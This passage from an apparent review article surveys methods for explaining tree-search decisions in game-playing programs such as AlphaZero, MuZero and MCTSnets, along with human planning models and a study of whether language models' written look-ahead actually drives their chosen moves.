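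In the capture example, a proof that Black's knight move forces checkmate would explain the rejection without relying on the network's value estimate. Such proofs are mostly available near the end of a game or in short forced lines.

Other extensions can put a move in context by recording its average result across all simulated games, whatever the position, or how well it does as a reply to a particular move. In a second Breakthrough position, the chosen move averaged 0.28 across all simulated games but 0.72 as a reply to the opponent's last move. The explanation can therefore be that a generally mediocre move is strong here. These statistics also depend on games played out in full, so proven results would carry over to AlphaZero more easily.

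One of the printed examples shows how a correct reading of stored numbers can mislead. In a position from Gomoku, a game about making five in a row, the program had 221 legal moves and ran 4,671 simulations. The explanation describes the position as balanced but labels 89 of the moves a "highly likely win". It gives one rejected move a win probability of 100%, 45 percentage points above that of the chosen move. That estimate almost certainly rests on very few simulations, since the chosen move alone took 1,111. The explanation attributes the rejection to a slightly lower score in another statistic and doesn't mention the visit count. Kowalski and colleagues present the tool as a proof of concept and have not tested it with users.

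### Letting a language model read the tree

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, answer questions about the search tree without formal logic. A language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns. A rule-based check, which still involves a person, then determines whether the tree contains enough evidence. If it doesn't, the search continues from the relevant node. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, average values and estimated risks.

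The researchers tested the system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole.

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| Identified the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identified the state | 20 of 21 |
| Identified the action | 15 of 21 |
| Identified the path | 19 of 21 |
| Decided correctly whether the tree held enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
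| Answer mentioned the agent's decision | 16 of 21 |
| Answer mentioned the risk | 19 of 21 |
| Answer passed all keyword checks | 15 of 21 |

The perfect score belongs to the rule-based check and says nothing about the language model's ability to judge evidence. The last three rows record only whether an answer mentions certain items, not whether it describes them correctly. (The paper's text also gives 15 rather than 16 for the agent's decision.)

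In the one answer printed in full, the system explains that the agent moved left because that move had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. The answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another, and it omits one of the available moves. A program could catch the conflicting risk figures by comparing every number in the answer with the saved tree. Lu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and have not yet run a user study or evaluated the additional search separately.

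### Searching further after the decision

MCTS gives few visits to the moves people tend to ask about, which is a reason to search those moves further. In the invented tree, the capture had only 12 of 400 visits. Suppose a tool adds 400 simulations below it and finds that White can answer the knight move with a winning sacrifice. The capture's average rises to 0.50, and the tool reports that White should have taken the pawn. This may be excellent advice, but it doesn't explain why the program played the rook move, because when the program decided, the sacrifice wasn't in the tree and the capture's average was −0.18.

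The same problem arises when the new search supports the original decision, though it is harder to notice. If the extra simulations find a second, deeper refutation of the capture, the tool may cite it as the reason for the program's choice, even though the original search never reached that line. Lu and colleagues say that further search prevents explanations based on incomplete evidence. That helps someone who wants to know whether the capture is good. But the program made its decision on incomplete evidence, and an accurate account of the decision has to include what was missing.

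The limits of the recorded tree are clearest when the search never tried a move. Baier and Kaisers describe a chess student who asks why the program didn't capture the enemy queen. The search may have skipped the capture entirely because the program's chess knowledge already ruled out the exchange. In a program like AlphaZero, that knowledge would be the policy's low prior for the capture, and explaining the prior would require examining the network. A new search can produce a convincing refutation of the capture, but that refutation played no part in the original decision.

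Baier and Kaisers also warn against judging the original search in hindsight. Even if the new search finds that the student was right, the original search may have allocated its limited search budget sensibly.

A tool that runs new simulations after a decision can avoid most confusion by storing them separately and leaving the original tree unchanged. If it merges them, the averages along the affected path no longer match the ones that decided the move, and the visit counts include visits the tool forced. Baier and Kaisers's "think about" command adds search below a move the player chooses, then shows the principal variations from before and after and whether the preferred move has changed. Another of their commands repeats the search assuming a particular opponent reply to a given move, and compares the results with the original search. The original tree has to be saved because rerunning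 the search on the same position can build a different tree and choose a different move.

The transit study included answers based on additional search. Participants rated these slightly higher than the other answers for conveying how accurate the planner is (4.08, compared with 3.96 and 3.98). Participants weren't asked whether an answer described the original decision or the new search, so the ratings can't settle this issue.

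DecodeChess, a commercial service, always explains a search that it runs itself. According to its page *Learn the WHY Behind Chess Moves*, it offers short comments on every move of a game or a longer report on one position, covering threats, plans, concepts and the role of each piece. It explains moves recommended by Stockfish 12, which usually searches about 24 moves deep on the company's servers, according to DecodeChess' *Answering Frequently Asked Questions*. These recommendations can differ from the graph beside the board, according to the same page, because the latter comes from a shallower search in the user's browser.

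A user who uploads a game played by Leela would thus get an explanation of Stockfish's move preferences, not of Leela's choices in the game. Stockfish 12 also evaluates positions with a neural network, so an explanation based on its tree also ends at an unexplained value. DecodeChess keeps its algorithm secret, and neither page reports a test of how accurate the explanations are.

### Simpler models that imitate the search

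Researchers can also train a small, readable model to imitate a search program's play in general, rather than explain a single tree. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) tried this in 43 board games in *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, starting with policies trained, much like AlphaZero's, to imitate a search. These policies contain no deep network and score a move by adding up weights for small patterns around it, such as completing a line of five pieces. Each policy can use hundreds of patterns, which often overlap, so its weights are hard to interpret.

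The researchers therefore condensed each policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patterns. A tree five questions deep uses at most 31 patterns. Trees with more readable output usually played worse. Trees that returned a raw score for each move tended to be strongest, followed by trees that sorted moves into the best quarter, the middle half and the worst quarter. Chains of simple if-then rules were the weakest.

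The small trees were still good enough to guide a search. Across 30 games, a search guided by the three-class trees with a depth of three had a median win rate of 73% against an unguided search, compared with 69% for a search guided by the full policies. Soemers and colleagues think the small trees did better because they take less time to compute. They did not measure how often a tree chose the same move as the original search, and a tree can play well for different reasons than the program it replaces.

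Policies trained to match visit counts produced weaker trees than policies trained with an objective that puts less weight on the search's exploration. Some trees with a single question performed about as well as ten-level trees built from visit counts. These results support Miłosz and colleagues' description of visit counts as a noisy stand-in for the best move.

Inspecting individual trees gave mixed results. In Hex, one tree gives a move a 22% chance of being the best if it blocks a possible connection between two enemy pieces, and 1% otherwise, which is sound basic strategy. Another Hex tree starts with a pattern that has no strategic meaning the researchers know of, and they suspect it reflects the weak search used in training. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a tree selected a pattern that amounts to playing in the center.

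A substitute of this kind could answer the question about the capture with a rule, for example that queen captures within reach of an enemy knight tend to be bad. The rule might be true and useful to a beginner, but the answer would be the same for every position with that pattern, including those where the search rejected the capture for another reason or selected it.

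## Search in a learned model of the game

The tools that explain a saved tree need each node to be a position a person can look at. AlphaZero's and Leela's trees meet this condition because their searches apply the rules of the game to compute each new position. MuZero's search uses a neural network for this step instead, so every node below the root is a list of numbers that need not match any legal position.

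### Three networks in place of the rules

MuZero splits its work among three networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call representation, dynamics and prediction:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation network *h* turns recent observations *o* into a hidden state *s*⁰, which is the root of the search tree. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari games they are the last 32 screen images. The dynamics network *g* takes a hidden state and a candidate move *a* and returns the next hidden state and any reward *r* for the move. The prediction network *f* computes a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's two heads do from a board position.

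To evaluate a line of two moves, the program runs *h* once on the real board, applies *g* for each move, and runs *f* on the result. It never constructs the board after either move. The rest of the search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, so a saved tree still contains priors, visit counts and averages.

In training, the program encodes a position from a recorded game and applies *g* to the next five moves of that game. The loss compares the predicted policies with the search's visit shares, and the predicted values and rewards with what happened in the game. It does not compare hidden states with boards. The aim is a value-equivalent model, in which a sequence of moves earns the same total reward as in the real game, whatever the hidden states look like.

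MuZero checks whether moves are legal only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves, although the policy learns to give them little probability because they never occur in training games. The search can also continue after the game has ended. Training treats a finished game as staying in its final state, so the network should keep predicting the same result.

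In a board game, an analyst can recover the board for a node by replaying the moves from the root under the real rules, as long as they are all legal. But the value stored at that node was computed from the hidden state, which may no longer encode every stone correctly. An explanation that shows the replayed board beside the stored value could therefore pair a correct position with the value of a slightly different one. Running *h* and *f* on the replayed board would reveal some of these cases, because the new value would differ from the stored one.

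The hidden state may also contain more than a description of the board. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, although it used 16 blocks per evaluation and AlphaZero used 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero stores the results of computation in the tree, so that each use of the dynamics network builds on work done at the parent node.

### Mapping the hidden states

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) were the first to visualize these hidden states, in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, a much simpler task than Go. A car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. They plotted the hidden state, which had only four or eight numbers, in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

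The plots largely preserved the car's position and velocity, even though the network was not trained to represent them. They also separated states that have similar positions and velocities but very different values. The researchers then plotted one successful run in two ways, first by encoding each real observation with *h*, and then by encoding only the first observation and applying *g* to the same actions. The two paths went through different regions of the space in repeated experiments.

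Such a divergence does not necessarily ruin the planning, because *f* may still output the right value in both regions. In another test, the agent saw the real state only at intervals and relied on its own hidden states in between. All versions of MuZero still solved the task when they saw every tenth state. A version with an added loss that pulled the two paths together could rely on its hidden states for a whole 200-step episode, although it was trained with only three imagined steps. These results come from one run per version. The divergence is still a problem for interpretation, because a probe trained on encoded observations may fail on the hidden states in the tree.

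### Decoding imagined positions

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a fourth network, a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screen images. They trained a separate program for each of five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku on a 15×15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

The decoder's errors were part of the training loss, so training pushed the hidden states to encode the board. The results can't show how much of the board an ordinary MuZero represents. A decoder trained afterwards on a fixed network would have tested that. Guei and colleagues did check whether the decoder changed how well the programs played.

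| Game | Score with decoder | Score without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The differences follow no clear pattern. Go programs trained with other settings for the added losses ranged from 919 to 1,131 Elo, so the 89-point gain may mean little. Hamrick and colleagues had also tried a reconstruction loss and found that it made the model slightly more accurate without qualitatively changing MuZero's behavior.

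Guei and colleagues decoded hidden states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps. In Go and Gomoku, the stones stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts. In Breakout, the decoder missed the ball even when the hidden state came directly from a real screen, so the dynamics network doesn't cause every error.

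The programs also used their learned models to simulate entire games from the first position. In the board games, the decoded positions followed the course of the real game despite individual mistakes. In the Atari games, the decoded images stayed close to the real ones over five steps, the number used in training, but not over a whole game. Errors were generally larger for positions from games played early in training, which the final program rarely reaches. In Go and Gomoku, errors were also larger for the second player's moves.

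One decoded Gomoku search tree contains nodes that correspond to no real position. In one, a player puts a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completes five in a row after Black has already won. The decoded boards for these nodes are blurry, but the values of the nodes below Black's win still favor Black. When the researchers ran the learned model for up to 100 steps past the end of 500 games, the value stayed accurate for about the first ten steps.

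Nodes beyond the end of the game become more common as the end approaches and as the tree grows. They may do little harm to the program's play if their values are right, but they complicate any explanation. The principal variation could continue past a win, and the visit counts include simulations of moves after the game has ended. Because the search doesn't mark where a game ends, it can't record the proven wins that some explanation tools use.

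### How far search corrects the model's errors

Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because planning corrects the errors. Using recorded games, they compared the network's values for real positions with its values for imagined positions after the same moves. They compared values for single positions and, as their main evidence, averages over 15 and 30 positions. In the board games, 15 and 30 match the average depths of search trees built with about 400 and more than 10,000 simulations, respectively.

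In Go, the averages had much smaller errors than the single values, probably because some imagined values were too high and others too low. In Gomoku, the error leveled off at around 0.2, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, which suggests that the errors mostly had the same sign.

The researchers also argue theoretically that the search still converges on the best move if the average error for each move shrinks to zero as simulations accumulate. The Go results fit this condition reasonably well, but the Pong results don't. A constant error in Pong might still be harmless, because adding the same amount to every move's value doesn't change how the moves rank. But if the model overrates some moves more than others, further simulations won't necessarily correct the ranking.

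The averages come from games that were played, whereas a search also explores moves that the program would rarely play. Search also returns more often to moves with high values, including those that the model overrates, so errors in a real tree may cancel less well. The comparison uses the network's own value for the real position as its standard, so averaging can at best recover that value, which may be wrong.

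Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations during play. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The gains in Go don't by themselves prove that search corrects the model, since AlphaZero, which uses the exact rules, also gains from more search.

In a more informative comparison by Schrittwieser and colleagues, full-size MuZero played Go about as well as AlphaZero, even with ten seconds per move, which allowed about a hundred times the search used in training. Using a learned model therefore weakened its play little, if at all. Guei and colleagues studied far smaller programs, with two or three blocks and 16 to 18 simulations per move in training, so the errors they measured may differ in size from those in full-size MuZero.

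### Judging moves the program rarely plays

A player who asks "why not this move?" usually has in mind a move the program seldom chooses. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the model can judge such moves. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents each on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For a sequence of *h* actions, they measured the model's error as

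$$\left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k \right|$$

where *r* is the real reward at each step, *u* is the reward the model predicts, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight.

When the agent followed its own policy, the model's error was close to zero over short sequences and grew as they lengthened to the five or ten steps used in training. The model is therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data. He et al. then tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions from sampled states. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play.

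They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors on the better policies that the agent learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because when the search finds a better policy, the model may not predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps.

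To test how this affects planning, the researchers ran the search with either the learned model or the real environment, and with either the policy's priors or equal priors for all actions. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model so that the network's estimates couldn't compensate for the model's errors. With equal priors, search in the learned model worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. With the policy's priors, it improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, though much less than search in the real environment did, and it never beat the policy in Breakout.

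Measurements in the pole task showed that the priors kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, and that the model's errors along the simulated lines were smaller. A low prior mainly saves simulations in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search away from states where the model is unreliable.

Explanations of why MuZero rejected a move are less trustworthy because its search uses a learned model. If a rejected move has a low average value in the tree, the move may be bad or the model may have misjudged what follows it. Adding simulations below the move, as some explanation tools do, takes the search further into positions unlike those the model was trained on.

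He and colleagues didn't test any board games, and their measure wouldn't transfer directly to Go, where the only reward comes at the end. MuZero's strength in Go suggests its model errors matter less there, at least for the moves its search usually considers.

### Newer evidence on accuracy and planning

Part of the inaccuracy may come from the training objective. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero's usual loss doesn't always lead to the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections.

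Research from 2026 has mostly moved to other agents that plan with learned models. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measured how well the hidden states an agent imagines match those it encodes from real observations after the same actions. A score of 100% means perfect agreement. The table shows results for two agents that must swing up and balance a pole on a cart.

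| Agent | Input | Agreement after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Exact physical state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image plus velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | Exact physical state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image plus velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 did almost equally well with a model that was nearly useless after 30 steps. It learns a policy and a value function for the task, as MuZero does, and these may make up for the model's errors. LeWM learns only the model and plans with it afterwards. Its model was much more accurate but still not good enough, partly because the swing takes longer than 30 steps. An agent's reward is therefore a poor guide to whether the future it imagines is accurate.

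Training a model to predict states accurately can even lower its success rate. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained a model for simulated movement and manipulation tasks solely to predict how close each imagined state is to the goal, and compared it with a version trained to predict the next hidden state. The second version cut the prediction error by a factor of between ten and 100 million, but its success rate did not improve on any of the four datasets. On one it fell from 78.4% to 28.0%, and on another from 79.2% to zero, because the encoder had learned hidden states that were trivially easy to predict. The architecture lacked the usual safeguards against this, so the comparison overstates the harm of training for accurate prediction.

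The model may not select a good plan even when the search finds one. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that in a maze task, a small search had a successful plan among its final candidates in 90.3% of episodes, but the highest-scoring plan succeeded in only 56.2%. In a block-pushing task, a larger search with the same scoring raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%.

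### When the search rules are learned too

MuZero's nodes are hard to interpret, but its search combines their values by a known formula. The program in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) uses the real rules of Sokoban, so every node is a real position, but neural networks decide which moves to simulate and how to combine the results.

Each node stores a vector *h* of 128 numbers instead of an average value. An embedding network computes the vector when the search first reaches a position. A simulation policy reads the vectors to choose moves on the way down the tree. On the way back up, a backup network updates each parent:

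$$h_{\text{parent}} \leftarrow h_{\text{parent}} + g(\phi)\, f(\phi)$$

Here φ contains the parent's vector, the child's vector, the move and its reward. The learned function *f* computes a change, and *g*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to apply. Neither is related to MuZero's networks of the same names. After the last simulation, a readout network turns the root's vector into a probability for each move.

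If three simulations through a move return 0.6, 0.6 and −0.9, ordinary MCTS stores their average, 0.1, regardless of their order. An MCTSnet might largely ignore the bad result or give it more weight than the other two combined. The order can also matter, because each update depends on the vector produced by the previous one. The code specifies when the backup network runs, but the network's trained parameters determine how it uses each result.

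Visit counts also lose their usual meaning. The program uses them only to recognize new positions, and the readout network can choose a move that the search rarely visited. A heavily visited move may have been useful to examine without being a good one to play.

Guez and colleagues trained all the parts of MCTSnet together to predict the moves of an ordinary search with about 2,000 simulations per move. With 25 simulations, MCTSnet solved 84% of new Sokoban levels. Ordinary MCTS with a trained value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. A stronger search, with a trained policy and a PUCT-like rule, solved about 65%.

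MCTSnet also outperformed a version in which simulated moves left the position unchanged. So it does use information from future positions, and the larger network alone doesn't explain its success. A version that simulated random moves still performed reasonably well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the program stores and combines information.

Guez and colleagues didn't investigate what the vectors contain. A saved MCTSnet tree would show which positions the program considered and in what order, but not whether a given position counted for or against a move. To find that out, a researcher would have to study the vectors and the backup network with probes and interventions, as others have done with the activations of Leela's network.

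## Testing whether a visible search explains the chosen move

Psychologists who study how people plan have even less evidence to work with than researchers who study MCTSnet, because human thinking leaves no saved tree. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, in which researchers write down several procedures a player might be following, fit each to the player's moves, and see which predicts the moves best.

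The same method can test language models, which often write out possible lines of play before they choose a move. This written search tree is visible, but it may have little effect on the choice.

### A model of how people play four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that predicts individual players' moves in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, but the patterns that matter are simple enough to list.

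The model starts from a heuristic function, a quick score for a position:

$$h(s) = w_0\,\big[\phi_0(s,\text{own}) - \phi_0(s,\text{opp})\big] + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\big[C_{\text{own}}\,\phi_i(s,\text{own}) - C_{\text{opp}}\,\phi_i(s,\text{opp})\big]$$

The first term compares how close each side's pieces are to the center. The other four features φ count patterns: two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces on the same line, three in a row and four in a row. Each *w* is a weight. The factors *C* let a pattern count differently for the player whose turn it is, because that player can win immediately from three in a row, while the other side's three can still be blocked.

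The model then builds a tree by scoring the position after every legal move, dropping moves that score far below the best one, and looking further along the line that currently seems best for both sides. After each step, it passes the new values up by minimax. The paper illustrates this with a position in which Black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model expands the first and finds three replies for White, scored 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 from Black's side. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the first move's score drops to 0.3, below the second's. Averaging the three replies equally would give the first move 3.4 and keep it above the second, so the choice depends on how the values are combined as well as on what the tree contains.

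To reproduce human mistakes, the model also leaves out some patterns at random, adds noise to its scores and occasionally plays a random move. The researchers fitted its ten parameters separately for each player.

In games among 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held out from fitting. Guessing among 20 empty squares would be right 5% of the time. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared the model with 22 alternatives, including one that looked only one move ahead and one that used MCTS. They found that tree search, the pattern-based score and a way to overlook patterns were all essential for predicting people's moves. They chose the main model as a simple representative of the models with these features, so the data don't establish its exact search procedure.

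A model can predict moves without following the steps a person takes, so the researchers also tested it on other data. The trees it built helped predict how long players thought, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a smaller experiment with ten players, the squares the model examined had a correlation of 0.54 with where the players looked. These correlations are moderate, but there is no obvious reason to expect them from a procedure that only happened to choose similar moves.

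The fitted models searched four to six moves ahead, and further as players gained experience. Over five sessions, 30 players gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. In another experiment, the estimated depth rose when players had more time per move, as it should if it measures planning.

The absolute depth is less certain. The model stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has settled. A version that stops once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower depths, but the moves alone aren't enough to set its stopping threshold. The finding that experts plan further ahead held for a range of thresholds.

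### AlphaZero agents on the same game

In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained AlphaZero agents on four-in-a-row and compared what the agents had learned with the human model. The eight best agents were on average 90 Elo points stronger than the best human player, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63%.

Probes detected three in a row in an intermediate layer and the value head, but they didn't detect two in a row, which the human model also uses. The agents failed 45% of 92 puzzles in which the player to move can force a win within five moves. In some of these failures, they blocked the opponent's patterns instead of building their own threats.

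To see whether the missing patterns mattered, Lin and colleagues added the human model's heuristic function, including the two-piece patterns, to the network's policy and value outputs. Puzzle accuracy improved by 13%. This suggests that the network's evaluations were part of the problem, but both outputs changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper doesn't report the number of simulations per move or results for the network alone, so the failures could also come from a search too short to overcome a low prior, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

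The size of the failure is also uncertain. A later workshop version, *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* (2024), reports a failure rate of 93% and an improvement of 15%. Failure rates this different must come from different agents, puzzles or scoring rules. The improvement could be a relative gain, which would raise accuracy from 7% to about 8%, or a gain in percentage points, which would raise it to about 22%.

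Researchers could compare the agents more directly by running each one with and without search, replacing the policy and the value one at a time, and varying the number of simulations. They can do this with AlphaZero because its parts are separate pieces of code, but with people they have to infer each part's contribution from a fitted model.

### Extracting trees from written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Each model received the board as text and could write out its reasoning before giving a move. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for 13 models, so the analysis covers 9,696 reasoning traces from the other 14. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

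GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. Each move considered for the player becomes a first-level branch, each possible reply goes below the move it answers, and so on. For example, if a trace contains two candidate moves, with two replies to the first and none to the second, its tree has two first-level branches, and the first splits in two. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves that appear explicitly in the trace.

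The researchers checked this step against 140 traces that a person had converted by hand. GPT-5's trees matched the hand-converted ones exactly in 75% of cases, and half of the mismatched trees differed by at most about one position. GPT-5 found 97% of the first moves but only 84% of the moves at the fourth level. It missed and invented deep moves about equally often, so its trees weren't systematically too shallow.

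Most of the trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.0 to 3.5 moves depending on the language model, compared with four to six in the human study. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a fitted model, while the language-model figure is a count of moves written in the text. A person might also write down only part of what they considered.

Language models that wrote larger trees tended to win more games. Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from both the number of first moves considered and the depth of the tree, and only the number of first moves mattered. This is modest evidence that depth doesn't help, because the study covered 14 language models and breadth and depth were correlated. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two levels of reasoning effort, and it wrote larger trees and won more games at the higher level. The higher level also allows more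 reasoning of other kinds, such as more careful reading of the board, so the extra search may not be the reason for the extra wins, though the researchers take the result as causal evidence that search helps.

### Which part of the tree predicts the move

To test which parts of a tree matter, Chen and colleagues scored positions with the same kind of heuristic function as the human study, then varied how the values travel up the tree. One formula covers most of their comparisons:

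$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\operatorname*{best}_{s'} V(s')$$

Here *s*′ runs over the positions directly below *s* in the tree, and "best" means the maximum on the language model's turn and the minimum on the opponent's. A position with nothing below it gets its score *h*. Setting γ = 1 gives the full-tree model, which applies minimax to the whole trace. Setting γ = 0 gives the first-step model, which the researchers call myopic because it scores only the position right after each candidate move. A discount model estimates γ from the data. The no-tree model ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

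Each fitted model turns the values into probabilities, in proportion to *e* raised to the power of *V*. Applied to the earlier position with two candidate moves, the formula gives these predictions:

| Fitted model | Value of first move | Value of second move | Probability of first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only (γ = 0) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 62% |
| Discount (γ = 0.5) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Full tree (γ = 1) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 18% |

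If a language model wrote down this tree and played the first move, the first-step model would have predicted the choice better. The researchers fitted each predictive model's weights to each language model, then added up such comparisons over all usable turns. They left out one language model that produced fewer than 20 usable trees.

The first-step model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 remaining language models. Only the first-step model was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree model was right on 512. The estimated γ was close to zero for every language model. In the human study, by contrast, the model with tree search had predicted people's moves better than the one without.

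To check that the fitting procedure can tell the two models apart, the researchers simulated moves from each fitted model and tested whether the procedure identified the right one. It did for 12 of the 13 language models. They also repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns, in case the ones from the human study suited only shallow evaluation. The first-step model still fitted best, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three language models, so it is too strong to say that deeper positions play no role in those three.

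The full-tree model may also have a disadvantage that these checks don't remove, because it compares values from different depths. If the trace names a reply to one candidate but not to another, the full-tree model scores the first after the opponent has moved and the second before. A strong reply lowers the first candidate's value, as in the example, but the second candidate isn't tested against a reply. Language models may well write more about the move they are going to play, and the full-tree model would then tend to undervalue that move. The fitted weights can only partly compensate for this.

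Part of the trees' advantage over the no-tree model comes from how the test was set up. Chen and colleagues excluded turns in which the chosen move was missing from the tree, and a move could enter the tree merely because it appeared in the trace as the final choice. The 140 hand-converted traces contain about six candidate moves each, so a random guess among them would be right about 17% of the time, compared with 5% for a guess among 20 empty squares. The advantage was smallest for language models that considered many moves, which is consistent with much of it coming from having fewer moves to choose from.

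### Removing parts of the reasoning

Better prediction shows only a correlation, so the researchers also edited the traces of three language models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the moves it mentioned. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the original model as its own finished reasoning, and had it state a move immediately.

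Deleting only the paragraphs that announce the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often deleting more changed the move.

| Deleted along with the final decision | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The largest branch for another move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| The chosen move's branch, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
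| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The written reasoning affects the move, since deleting the chosen move's branch changes the answer far more often than deleting another branch. But the paragraphs about first moves are almost enough on their own to preserve the choice, and restoring the replies makes little further difference. This result supports the first-step model independently, because it doesn't depend on the heuristic function or on how values are passed up a tree.

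The experiment doesn't show that the deeper lines had no influence. Suppose the language model follows a line for five moves, finds a win, and then writes in a new paragraph that the first move looks strongest. The researchers would restore that paragraph because it mentions only a first move, even though the judgment in it came from the deeper line. The experiment can test whether the model needs the deeper text when it states its move, but not whether that text shaped the judgments written after it.

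A stricter experiment would cut off the language model's reasoning trace before any verdict, change the deep line so that the opponent has a winning reply, and let the model continue. If the model still chose the same move without accounting for the reply, the deep line would have had little effect on its choice.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why language models might make little use of their own look-ahead. The transformer may be poor at carrying values back through a long text, or it may have learned to rely on obvious threats instead. Ignoring distant positions may also be sensible if the language model often makes mistakes in tracking the board. MuZero has a similar problem because errors in its learned model grow with depth, but its search still includes the values of deep positions.

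### From prediction to mechanism

AlphaZero's code specifies how the search affects the chosen move. Every value the search collects enters the averages above it in the tree, so even a deep line contributes to the final choice, although its effect may be too small to change the move. No such rule connects a written line to the final answer in a language model, so Chen and colleagues had to test for a connection.

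Even so, fitting models to AlphaZero's moves could mislead us about how it chooses them. A model consisting only of Leela's policy would predict virtually all of the engine's moves on the puzzles that the network solves without search, even though the engine selects those moves by visit count. On Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, the same model would almost always be wrong once the engine had a normal search budget. We can tell two procedures apart only in positions where they choose different moves, and a sample of ordinary positions may contain few of these.

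Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research on people. Researchers took certain patterns of behavior in a widely used task with two successive choices as signs of planning. Later studies showed that a sophisticated form of learning from past rewards could produce those patterns without planning, and that planning with wrong assumptions about the task could look like a lack of planning.

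The best-fitting model is also only the best of those researchers thought to compare. To find out what a model misses, they can train a neural network to predict the same players' moves and look at where the network predicts better than the model. For four-in-a-row, this led researchers to add an opening bias to their model and adjust how it represents people's endgame play. Chen and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison, so it is unclear how much of the language models' play the first-step model leaves unexplained.
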